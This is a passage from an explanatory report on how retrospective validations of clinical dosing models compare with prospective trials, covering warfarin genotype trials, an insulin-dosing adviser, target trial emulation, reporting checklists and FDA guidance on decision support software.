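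To measure the benefit, the team needed the true value of a rule, so they split the patients in two. In the hardest test, they estimated the value of high-dose prescribing using only the records of patients who received low doses. They treated the average score of the patients who received high doses as the true value. Adding the annotations cut the root mean square error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When they split patients by sex instead, the two groups had received similar doses, the ordinary estimate was already accurate, and the annotations added little. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, and combining two language models didn't beat the better one alone.

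These are large improvements where records are weakest, but the score is an imperfect measure. Patients who got 40 mEq probably had lower potassium to begin with than those who got 20, so their average score reflects their condition before treatment as well as their dose. The score is also a poor guide to potassium safety. If the normal range starts at 3.5 mmol/L, a dangerously low level of 2.5 still scores 0.92, while a sodium of 130, only slightly below a normal range starting at 135, scores 0.14.

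Mandyam and colleagues checked the language models' accuracy only at the doses patients had received. In predicting whether a patient's level would be low, normal or high, the models had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium, where 1 is perfect. These scores didn't show which model's annotations would be best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet forecast potassium most accurately, but annotations from o1 gave the best estimates of value. For sodium, o3-mini forecast least accurately, yet its annotations were among the two best sets. All five models are now old, and newer ones would probably forecast better, but better forecasts at the recorded doses wouldn't show how accurate the models are at other doses.

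A stricter check would use patients whose dose could easily have been different. A team could predict potassium after 40 mEq for patients who got 20, then compare the average prediction with the average level measured in similar patients who got 40. The comparison would still assume no unmeasured confounding, but it would test predictions for doses the patients did not receive, which are the ones the team needs.

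## How well have retrospective verdicts held up in prospective studies?

Estimates from past records can't establish what a new dose will do, but researchers can test a model's doses on new patients. They have done this for few dosing models after a retrospective validation. Warfarin algorithms have the longest history of trials, and their retrospective test was about as good as such a test can be.

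### A good score on the final dose

Doctors monitor warfarin with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which is about 1 in people who don't take the drug. The usual target is 2 to 3, because patients may get clots below that range and may bleed above it. Doctors adjust the dose until the INR settles, and that stable dose can serve as the patient's reference dose.

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium used such doses in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). From the records of 4,043 patients, the consortium built one algorithm that used only clinical details and another that added genetic data. The two genes involved are CYP2C9, which affects how fast the liver removes warfarin, and VKORC1, which carries the code for the enzyme that warfarin blocks. The consortium then counted how often each algorithm came within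 20% of the stable dose in 1,009 other patients:

| Stable dose | Clinical algorithm | Clinical and genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 21 mg a week or less | 33.3% | 49.4% |
| 49 mg a week or more | 7.2% | 24.8% |

These two groups made up 46% of the patients, and the genetic data helped them most, so the average gain was smaller. According to ABC News' *Genetics May Help Fine-Tune Warfarin Dosage*, the genetic algorithm missed the stable dose by about 8.5 mg a week on average, the clinical one by about 10 mg, and a fixed dose of 35 mg a week by 13 mg. Clinical details alone therefore provided two-thirds of the improvement over a fixed dose, and adding genetic data reduced the average error by about another 0.2 mg a day.

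*Testing of VKORC1 and CYP2C9 alleles to guide warfarin dosing* cites a retrospective comparison of outcomes, in which genotyped patients had 31% fewer hospital admissions than matched patients from an earlier period. Patients and care may have differed between the two periods, so this was much weaker evidence than the dose predictions.

### Two trials with different answers

Two large randomised trials published in 2013 tested whether dosing algorithms that use genetic information improved treatment. *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reported on COAG, which enrolled 1,015 patients at 18 American centres. For the first five days, a genetic algorithm set the doses for one group and a clinical algorithm set them for the other. After that, staff adjusted both groups' doses by the same method. Capsules hid the warfarin dose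 from patients and clinicians for the first four weeks.

Patients in the genetic group spent 45.2% of the time in the target range, compared with 45.4% in the clinical group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.4 to 3.1 percentage points, which rules out the 5.5-point gain the trial was designed to detect.

The other trial, EU-PACT, enrolled 455 patients and found a clear benefit. The genotype-guided group spent 67.4% of three months in the target range, compared with 60.3% for the control group. *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin* (Pirmohamed and Nicholson, 2013) also reports that the genotype-guided group had fewer INRs of 4 or above and reached the target range in a median of 21 days, compared with 29 for the control group. Bleeding was about equally common in both groups, at 37% and 38%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *European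 Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin* (2014).

Much of the disagreement may come from what the control groups received. As Kimmel (2015) explains in *Warfarin pharmacogenomics*, COAG tested what genes add to clinical information, while EU-PACT compared an algorithm that used both with an almost fixed dose (20 mg over the first three days, or 15 mg for patients over 75). The retrospective figures fit this explanation, since they imply that the genetic algorithm's doses should be about 4.5 mg a week closer to the stable dose than a fixed dose, but only 1.5 mg closer than a clinical algorithm's.

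Other differences could have produced EU-PACT's benefit. Its genetic group took a larger share of the early warfarin on the first day and, unlike the control group, had the dose recalculated on day 4 or 5. Patients and clinicians could also tell which group a patient was in. Kimmel argues that people who know they are sensitive to warfarin may be more careful about their diet and have more blood tests. The trial is good evidence for the whole intervention, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from better dose prediction.

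Two more trials compared genetic with clinical algorithms. One, a branch of EU-PACT in the Netherlands and Greece, used two drugs similar to warfarin. The other, GIFT, enrolled patients having a hip or knee replaced (*Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*).

| Trial | Patients | Control group's dose | Outcome | Genetic group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAG | 1,015 | Clinical algorithm | Time in range, 4 weeks | 45.2% | 45.4% |
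| EU-PACT, UK | 455 | Almost fixed | Time in range, 3 months | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| EU-PACT, Netherlands and Greece | Under 560 | Clinical algorithm | Time in range, 3 months | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| GIFT | 1,597 | Clinical algorithm | Major bleeding, INR of 4 or more, clot or death | 10.8% | 14.7% |

The control group can't fully explain why the trials' results differed, since genetic data improved outcomes in GIFT even against a clinical algorithm. But GIFT also differed from COAG in other ways that could matter. It used the algorithm for 11 days instead of five, tested an additional gene, and counted harmful events instead of time in range. Its patients were 91% White, compared with 67% in COAG.

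If the control group's dose explains the gap between COAG and EU-PACT, a clinical algorithm should beat a fixed dose. Fahmi, El Bardissy and colleagues (2024) tested this in Qatar in *Clinical versus fixed warfarin dosing and the impact on quality of anticoagulation*. They compared 122 patients dosed by a clinical algorithm with 123 earlier patients who had started on a fixed dose. Time in range was 62.2% with the algorithm and 58.0% without it. They concluded that the algorithm did not improve control, but the interval for the difference, from −2.2 to 10.7 points, includes the 7-point gain in EU-PACT. The groups also differed; for example, 37% of the algorithm group received a larger starting dose, compared with 17% of the earlier patients.

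The EU-PACT result carried over to ordinary clinics. In *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing*, 119 patients at three British clinics that adopted genotype-guided dosing spent 62.7% of the time in the therapeutic range, compared with 55.3% for 93 patients at three matched clinics. The study did not randomise the clinics, but the difference is close to the one in EU-PACT.

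### Why a better first dose may change little

In COAG, the genetic starting algorithm was as accurate as earlier retrospective studies had suggested, missing the stable dose by an average of 1.3 mg a day, or about 9 mg a week. But the patients' INRs were no better controlled.

One reason is that the two algorithms often recommended nearly the same dose, differing by less than 1 mg a day for 563 of the 955 patients analysed. This can't fully explain the result, because the other 392 patients didn't benefit either. Their time in range was 45.1% with the genetic algorithm and 46.5% with the clinical one.

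Another reason is that doctors correct a wrong starting dose. Suppose a patient needs 5 mg a day. A crude rule starts her on 3 mg and a better one on 4 mg, and each INR check leads to a change that removes half of the remaining error:

| | Start | After 1 check | After 2 checks | After 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 3 mg | 4 mg | 4.5 mg | 4.75 mg |
| Better rule | 4 mg | 4.5 mg | 4.75 mg | 4.875 mg |

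The better rule halves the error in the starting dose, but patients dosed by the crude rule reach the better rule's starting dose after one INR check. A trial that measures INR control over weeks or months will therefore find only a small difference between the two rules.

*Genotype-guided versus traditional clinical dosing of warfarin in patients of Asian ancestry*, a trial in 322 patients, found that the genetic algorithm predicted stable doses well. Patients dosed with it needed an average of 1.77 dose changes in the first two weeks, against 2.93 with traditional dosing, but time in range did not differ significantly. In the Dutch and Greek trial, the genetic group was ahead on time in range after four weeks, at 52.5% against 47.5%, but most of that lead had gone by three months. In COAG, both groups were in range 40.3% of the time up to day 14.

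A starting algorithm can add less when the adjustment method is better. *A Randomized Trial of Pharmacogenetic Warfarin Dosing in Naïve Patients* compared genetic dosing with an Italian hospital's established chart, which predicted each patient's dose from early INR results. Patients' INR was in range 52% of the time with genetic dosing and 53% with the chart.

The retrospective score also leaves out patients who never reach a stable dose, and Kimmel points out that these may be the people whose bodies handle warfarin most unusually.

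The retrospective finding that the algorithms predicted Black patients' doses less accurately was a useful warning, and it led the COAG investigators to plan a separate analysis of those patients. Black patients' time in range was 35.2% with the genetic algorithm and 43.5% with the clinical one, compared with 48.8% and 46.1% among other patients. Black patients in the genetic group were also more likely to have an INR above 3. The genetic algorithm included CYP2C9 variants that are uncommon in African Americans and left out others that matter more for them, so it probably treated some slow metabolisers as normal and started them on too high a dose. Similar trials before COAG had included only three Black patients between them.

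### An insulin adviser that works from last week's data

There is only one chance to get the dose of morphine right at the end of surgery, but insulin for type 1 diabetes is given every day, so a program can test its conclusions on later doses. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a program that does this once a week.

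As in replay simulation, the program fits a model of blood sugar to a person's records, here from the past seven days. It then estimates the settings (the daily dose of long-acting insulin and the mealtime doses) that would have given the best control that week. For the next week, it recommends a mixture of the estimated settings and the ones the person actually used. The better the model explains the data, and the more certain the estimate, the more weight the estimated settings get.

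Suppose someone took 20 units of long-acting insulin a day and the program estimates that 26 would have been best. If it gives each figure equal weight, it recommends 23. A rule that moves only part of the way to the best dose is a poor standard for judging a morphine model, but it is a sensible precaution here because the person takes the 23 units and the following week's readings show whether to go further.

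Kobayati and colleagues enrolled 84 adults who injected their insulin and had an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of at least 7.5%. For 12 weeks, half used the program and half used the same app as an ordinary dose calculator, with settings that changed only if they or their doctors changed them. HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the program and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.40 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

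The result is encouraging, but the sensors showed no difference between the groups in time in, above or below the target range. A 0.4-point drop in HbA1c corresponds to an average blood sugar about 11 mg/dL lower, which should mean more time in range. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference and that the early sensors they used were inaccurate, and both explanations are plausible. The HbA1c interval also nearly reaches zero, so the true effect could be much smaller than 0.4 points.

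Total daily insulin was about the same in both groups, so the program didn't simply raise everyone's dose. It raised both long-acting and mealtime settings for 12 of its 42 users, lowered both for 11 and moved them in opposite directions for the other 19. Its changes were also much larger, with 15 people having their long-acting dose changed by more than 20%, compared with 2 in the control group. Clinicians had to approve cumulative changes of more than 30%, and they approved all 50 unchanged.

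The trial can't show that the program's estimates of last week's best settings were right. It compared frequent with infrequent adjustment, and a nurse who reviewed the readings every week might have done as well. Three earlier trials of similar advisory programs, with 80, 37 and 54 participants, found no improvement in blood sugar control. Kobayati and colleagues think their own trial may have succeeded partly because its participants started with poor control and had more room to improve.

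### A pilot in which doses hardly changed

CURATE.AI is a dosing program that learns only from the patient it is treating. For a single drug, it fits the curve

$$R = x_0 + x_1 c + y_1 c^2,$$

where $c$ is the dose and $R$ is the response, such as blood pressure. It then looks for the dose on that curve with the best response within the usual range. The curve has three unknown numbers, so the program needs results at three different doses. With exactly three, the curve passes through every point however noisy the readings are, which leaves nothing to show whether it is wrong.

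Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, tried the program in outpatient clinics in Singapore. They recruited 18 of a planned 40 patients. Thirteen completed the study, but only three had enough data for the program to start making recommendations. Most patients' blood pressure or blood sugar was already stable, and doctors were reluctant to change doses that seemed to work. This is the overlap problem within a single patient, because someone who has always taken 5 mg has no record of their response to 10 mg.

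Two of the three patients received usable recommendations. For a 30-year-old man with high blood pressure, the program recommended 7.5 mg of amlodipine at all four visits, and the doctor prescribed the same dose. For a 62-year-old woman with diabetes, the program recommended 36 to 38 units of insulin each time, while her doctor prescribed 34 units at the first three visits and 38 at the fourth. The doctor may have independently concluded that the higher dose was right, or may have been influenced by the program, since the researchers shared each recommendation before the doctor decided.

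The recommendation also depended on which readings the team used. The program recommended 10 mg at three of the four visits when it used the man's average pressure from a single clinic visit, but 7.5 mg every time when it used the home and clinic readings combined. The team chose the dose that most of the methods supported. Sumner and colleagues were testing feasibility and had no comparison group, so the pilot could not show whether patients did better.

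### Checking estimates against randomised data

Running a new trial for each model would be slow, but researchers can reuse trials that have already compared doses. *From algorithms to action* describes how to find a rule's value from such a trial by averaging the outcomes of patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched the rule. This is a concordance analysis, and random assignment removes its main flaw. Suppose a trial had assigned the 200 invented patients to the low or high dose at random. About 50 mild and 50 severe patients would have received the low dose, and 45 of the mild and 25 of the severe patients would have done well. That is 70%, the correct value of giving everyone the low dose, whereas the estimate from the records was 82%.

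A team can then apply its retrospective method to ordinary records and compare the estimate with the trial's result. *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation* did this for the choice between chemotherapy and no chemotherapy after surgery. The team used observational data to learn two decision trees that identified which patients would benefit. Without having seen the trial data, it sent the trees to the group that had run the matching trial, and it changed nothing afterwards. In the trial, the groups predicted to benefit did, with almost the same effect sizes as estimated, and the other groups did not.

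This is the most encouraging result of its kind, and it is much more convincing because the team had no access to the trial data. But the team designed its analysis to imitate that particular trial, and the decision was yes-or-no, with many patients for each option. When the decision is a continuous dose, far fewer patients receive a dose close to any one recommendation.

*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* uses two large trials for a related test. Researchers can group patients by the benefit a model predicts and compare the randomised arms within each group. If the model is right, the difference in outcomes between the arms should be larger in the groups with larger predicted benefits.

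Warfarin records provide a different kind of known answer, because each patient's stable dose shows which dose a rule should have chosen. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024) used these doses to calculate a rule's true score and compare it with three off-policy estimates. Kallus and Zhou used warfarin records in a similar way. Such tests are good at exposing unstable weights and poor smoothing. However, a rule scores well by getting close to the stable dose, and the COAG trial showed that getting closer does not necessarily help patients.

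Checks against trial results can also be unfavorable, as they were for Rhee's anticoagulant analysis and for the insulin doses in the virtual trials of blood sugar control. The typical error in estimates of the off-policy value of a continuous dosing rule is still largely unknown.

### A short and selective list

Outside warfarin and insulin, prospective results are scarce. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning programs in healthcare, finds that testing them on patients is rarely feasible because of the risk, and that researchers' methods for evaluating them retrospectively are inconsistent. The papers that introduced the AI Clinician and GLUCOSE contain only retrospective results. The planned OPIAID cohort will collect new data but won't test the algorithm's doses, because patients will receive the anaesthetist's dose.

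Many published gains would probably shrink in a trial. Rhee cites studies that reported improvements of 0.10 to 0.32 based on the programs' own estimates. Dividing these gains by five, the smallest factor of overestimation in the stroke registry, leaves 0.02 to 0.06, though Rhee offers this kind of calculation only as a rough illustration.

The models that reach a trial are also a selected group, because teams rarely try a model on patients after it does badly on past records. Suppose 30 of 100 models are really better than usual care, and a retrospective test passes 24 of those 30 and 28 of the other 70. If all 52 models that passed went to trial, 24 of them, or 46%, would succeed. The success rate would also be 46% if 46 of the 100 models were really better and the test were worthless, passing half of all models at random.

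Distinguishing a useful test from a worthless one requires trial results for the models that failed it. With the useful test, 6 of the 48 rejected models (about 13%) would have worked, compared with 46% if the test were worthless. Giving patients doses from a model that failed would be hard to justify, but researchers can also evaluate rejected models with a trial that randomises patients among doses already in common use, as long as the models recommend doses in that range.

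## How should such a validation be designed and reported?

Every retrospective estimate stands in for a trial in which some patients get the model's dose. The estimate is easier to check if the team first writes a protocol for that trial and then explains how the records supply each part of it. This method, which epidemiologists call target trial emulation, helps researchers avoid biases that come from a study's design. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one such bias.

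### Naming the target and writing down the trial

For the end-of-surgery morphine dose, a useful target is the average recovery of all eligible patients on the model's doses, compared with their recovery on the doses anaesthetists chose. In their Target Recommendation System framework, Gutman and colleagues say that staff should face a single decision at a known moment, with few options, no clear guideline and an outcome that clinicians consider meaningful. The morphine decision meets all of these conditions except having few options.

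In their case study of diuretics for heart failure patients with kidney injury, Gutman and colleagues reduced the choice to lowering the dose or not lowering it. They acknowledge that the second option mixes patients whose dose rose with patients whose dose stayed the same. Counting morphine doses within 1 mg of the recommendation avoids such broad groups.

The protocol might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | In the trial | In the records |
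|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults having one of a list of operations under general anaesthesia, with no nerve block that numbs the wound | The same, using only what staff knew before the dose |
| Time zero | 20 minutes before the expected end of surgery | 20 minutes before the recorded end |
| Doses compared | The model's dose, the anaesthetist's choice, or 0.1 mg/kg | The recorded dose, matched to each rule within 1 mg |
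| Assignment | Random | Adjustment for characteristics recorded before time zero |
| Follow-up | Until two hours after the patient leaves the operating theatre | The same, including patients who went to intensive care |
| Outcome | Pain on arrival, side effects and rescue treatment | The same, from the nurses' charts |
| Comparison | Difference in average outcome | The same difference, estimated |

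Selecting patients by operation, and counting no opioid as a dose of zero, makes it possible to test a recommendation of 0 mg. The planned OPIAID cohort consists of patients who need an opioid at the end of surgery, and the quickest way to find them in old records is to take everyone who received one. That leaves out patients whose anaesthetist chose to give none, so a recommendation of 0 mg can't be tested.

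Time zero matters because anaesthetists often give opioids in portions. Suppose an anaesthetist plans two portions of 5 mg, but the patient's breathing slows after the first and she withholds the second. The record shows 5 mg and slowed breathing. If the team sorts patients by total dose, it attributes this harm to the 5 mg dose, and 10 mg looks safer than it is. Follow-up has to start before the first portion, and the protocol has to specify when staff may stop giving portions. The team can use the darbepoetin study's method and copy each patient's record once for every strategy consistent with the first portion.

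Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (2025), turned this approach into a 21-item checklist called TARGET. Researchers who follow it describe each part of the target trial next to how they reproduced it in the data. They also report how many patients they excluded and why, how much data is missing and which assumptions the estimate needs. The abstract should make clear that nobody randomised the patients, and Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers may think a real trial took place.

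The TARGET checklist covers parallel-group comparisons that adjust for baseline differences. It wasn't designed for studies that use the anaesthetist on duty as an instrumental variable. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* advises against using the checklist to score a study's quality, since a team can report a bad design completely.

The protocol should be public before the analysis starts, or readers can't tell whether the team chose the 1 mg window after seeing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* found that 35% of emulation studies were registered and 16 of 49 said they used reporting guidance. It concludes that emulations are most useful when they can imitate the trial closely.

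### Counting the patients near each recommendation

Before estimating anything, the team should show how many patients received about the recommended dose, separately for low and high recommendations. These are invented figures for 20,000 patients:

| Recommended dose | Patients | Received a dose within 1 mg | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 mg | 3,000 | 900 | 620 |
| 4 to 8 mg | 9,000 | 4,100 | 3,300 |
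| 8 to 12 mg | 6,500 | 1,100 | 480 |
| Over 12 mg | 1,500 | 40 | 6 |

Overall, 31% of patients received about the recommended dose, but the 40 patients in the last row have to represent 1,500. If the weights in each row add up to the number of patients in it, the effective sample size for the whole table is about 800. Without the last row it is about 2,700, so the estimate becomes much more precise if the model makes no recommendation above 12 mg. The team could also keep those patients and report bounds for them.

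In their heart failure study, Gutman and colleagues estimated each patient's chance of getting either treatment and made recommendations only where that chance was between 0.21 and 0.9, which kept 461 of 530 test patients. They advise checking with clinicians whether the excluded patients make sense as a group, and whether vulnerable people are over-represented. For morphine, the excluded group would probably contain many frail patients.

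Gutman and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the whole analysis on the real patients and treatments with simulated outcomes, so that the team knows the true value of every rule. Without this step, a team could report a badly overestimated benefit as a real one. In the Gutman rehearsal, where lower scores were better, weighting estimated one rule's average score at −0.795. Its true score was −0.339, and even the best possible rule scored only −0.524. The doubly robust estimate was much closer, at −0.372.

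### Comparing the model with simple rules

A validation should test whether the model does better than simple dosing rules. For morphine, these include 0.1 mg per kilogram, which gives our 80 kg man 8 mg, and the average dose for each operation. Gutman and colleagues suggest also comparing the model with random treatment, the same treatment for everyone, and the treatment clinicians would most probably have chosen. In their rehearsal, lowering everybody's diuretic dose scored −0.136 and the doctors' choices scored −0.081, where lower is better.

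Here is how the main results might look for the 18,500 patients whose recommended dose was 12 mg or less. The outcome is the share who woke comfortable and had no serious side effect, and the numbers are again invented:

| Rule | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists' choices | 70% | 70% | 70% (69–71%) | 18,500 |
| Average dose for the operation | 71% | 71% | 71% (70–72%) | 6,900 |
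| 0.1 mg/kg | 74% | 72% | 72% (71–73%) | 4,800 |
| The model | 77% | 72% | 73% (71–75%) | 2,700 |

The outcome model correctly estimates the anaesthetists' results, a check that the dexmedetomidine program's outcome model failed. But its estimate for the dosing model is 4 points more favourable than the doubly robust estimate, which suggests a winner's curse. On the doubly robust figures, the dosing model beats the anaesthetists by 3 points and the weight-based rule by 1, and the last two intervals overlap. The weight-based rule, which needs only a calculator, could give a hospital most of the benefit.

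In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) asks for at least two kinds of estimate and argues that a disagreement between them is itself a result. Zhao also wants teams to report the share of decisions that fall outside the range the data can support, and the versions of the program they rejected. A 3-point lead is weaker evidence if the team tried 200 versions to get it.

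### Changing the assumptions

The comfortable-or-not outcome depends on how pain is weighed against side effects, so the team should repeat the analysis with other weights. Suppose the model's doses lower average pain by 0.4 points and raise the average severity of side effects by 0.25 points. The model's doses are then better overall unless side effects count for more than 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 times as much as pain. If the team reports that ratio, a reader who worries more about breathing than about pain can reach a different conclusion from the same data. The pain and side-effect zones that Karlsen and colleagues proposed would be another outcome to try.

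Besides rescoring the same recommendations, the team should retrain the model with the new weights and count how many doses change by more than, say, 2 mg. Zhao considers the specification flawed if small changes to the weights produce a very different rule. Zhao also advises against expressing absolute limits as large penalties, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. If patients with severe sleep apnoea should never get more than a certain dose, the software should enforce that limit.

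To look for unmeasured confounding, the team can check whether the model's doses also seem to improve pain on the morning before surgery, which the doses can't have affected. It should report how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to erase the 3-point lead. It should also apply the stroke study's test of removing baseline prognosis. Cashin and colleagues ask authors to describe such analyses in the methods and report all the results.

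Random splits of the data are too easy a test, since both parts share the same hospitals, staff and habits. With the Danish records from 2017 to 2023, a team could train on the years to 2021, choose among versions on 2022 and use 2023 once, for the final estimate. It should also keep one hospital out of training and model selection. The dosing model must stay frozen at that hospital, but the team has to estimate afresh how the anaesthetists there choose doses, because weights estimated elsewhere would be wrong. All of a patient's operations should be in the same part of the data.

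### Running the model without showing its advice

After retrospective validation, a hospital can run the model during real operations and store its recommendations without showing them to anyone, which developers call silent running or silent deployment. This can expose practical failures that past records may hide, such as a missing patient weight, a kidney test that arrives an hour late, or a recommendation that appears after the anaesthetist has already given the drug. Because the anaesthetist doesn't see the recommended dose, it can't influence the dose given and so increase agreement between the two, as it might have in the CURATE.AI pilot.

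Silent running also lets the team collect data that old records lack. Nurses can score every patient's pain on the same schedule. The anaesthetist can take a few seconds to note why she chose 6 mg and which other doses she would have accepted. Her notes would record some of the confounders that otherwise go unmeasured.

It can't supply the missing outcome, because the patient in our example would still get 6 mg. It also doesn't show how anaesthetists would react to the advice.

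### Randomising between two acceptable doses

A small extra step would supply that outcome. Before giving the drug, the anaesthetist enters the dose she plans and the range she would accept. If the model's dose is within that range and differs from hers, the computer picks one of the two at random. Suppose she plans 6 mg for our man and would accept anything from 5 to 10 mg. The model recommends 10 mg, so he has an even chance of getting either dose. Across many such patients, the difference in average outcome between the two groups estimates the effect of following the model, without assuming that the records contain every reason for the anaesthetist's choice of dose.

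There is a good case that such a trial would be ethical, because Danish anaesthesia staff chose widely different doses for the same patient. The trial report *Opioid administration guided by Surgical Pleth Index* (2025) also says it remains unclear whether high or low opioid doses during surgery lead to less pain afterwards. Patients would still need to consent, an independent group should watch for slowed breathing, and the recovery nurses shouldn't know which dose each patient got.

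Suppose the outcome is a recovery score from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the model's doses improve it by half a point. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting this needs about

$$n = 2 \times \frac{15.7 \times 2.5^2}{0.5^2} \approx 785$$

patients, somewhat more than the planned OPIAID cohort. If the model and the anaesthetist agree in 40% of cases, the team has to enrol about 1,310 to find them. The average benefit across all patients is then 0.3 points, because nothing changes for the 40%.

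If clinicians accept only half the distance to the model's dose and the benefit halves too, to a quarter of a point, the trial needs about 3,140 patients with different doses. The outcome also has to combine pain and side effects, because the model will raise some doses and lower others, and worse pain relief in the second group could cancel out the gain in the first. Even 3,140 patients are too few to measure rare harms, and the trial provides no evidence about recommendations outside the accepted range. But the team can check its retrospective method against the randomised result before relying on it for those doses.

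For drugs that patients take repeatedly, researchers can randomise the same person at many dosing decisions, a design called a micro-randomised trial. Zhao calls it a rigorous way to test phone-based health support, where each decision carries little risk. For opioids, *Decision support tools for adjusting perioperative opioid dosing* found no study that had tested individualised treatment.

### Other guidelines and the regulators

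TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, covers the reporting of clinical prediction models, and the OPIAID protocol follows it. TRIPOD+AI suits the part of a dosing model that predicts pain and side effects, but a team can complete every item without estimating whether the recommended doses would help anyone. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small live studies in which clinicians see the software's advice. Its items include who the users were, how the software fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice and what went wrong.

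Zhao divides the process into six steps: formulating the problem, checking that the data can answer it, estimating the value, stress testing, prospective study and monitoring after launch. Each study should state the highest step it reached. A retrospective validation that did everything described above would reach the fourth. The six steps are one researcher's proposal, not a consensus like TARGET, but stating the step would keep readers from mistaking a good estimate for a clinical result.

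In the United States, the law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse images, signals or patterns such as continuous monitor readings.
- It works from ordinary medical information.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without giving a specific treatment directive.
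- It lets the professional review the basis for the advice.

Software that tells an anaesthetist to give 10 mg of morphine would probably fail the last two conditions, because it names a specific dose and she has to decide within minutes, which the FDA considers too little time for an independent review. If the model reads continuous vital signs, it also fails the first. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, but that exception hardly fits a decision for which clinicians accept anything from 5 to 10 mg. The FDA lists a mealtime insulin calculator for patients among its examples of regulated devices.

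The guidance doesn't set out the clinical evidence a dosing device needs. For exempt software, the FDA recommends that developers describe their data, state whether they validated on independent data, and report the results of any clinical studies. In January 2026 it withdrew separate 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* by the law firm Sheppard Mullin (2026). European regulators are more explicit about design, at least for evidence on drugs. The European Medicines Agency and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence endorse the target trial framework, according to Hansford and colleagues.

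### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The table assumes that the team did each study well.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians' doses | The model recommends roughly what clinicians already give |
| Accurate predictions at the administered doses | The model predicts outcomes under current prescribing |
| Smaller distance from a reference dose | The model's doses are closer than clinicians' doses to what the rules or experts would have chosen |
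| Concordance analysis | Patients who happened to get about the recommended dose did better, for whatever reason |
| Off-policy estimate with good overlap | Average outcomes would improve by about this much, if the records contain every important reason for the dose |
| The same estimate in a later year and another hospital | The estimated gain isn't peculiar to one period or hospital, though a shared bias could still explain it |
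| Bounds | The rule's value lies in this range, if the stated limits on the missing outcomes hold |
| Simulation | The doses work if the simulator is right about the drug |
| Silent running | The software produces usable recommendations in time, from live data |
| Randomisation between close doses | Giving the recommended dose changed average outcomes by this much, within the range clinicians accepted |
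| Randomised trial of showing the advice | Using the model changed patients' outcomes by this much in these hospitals |
| Monitoring after launch | Results have held up or worsened since the trial, as far as changes in patients and practice allow a comparison |
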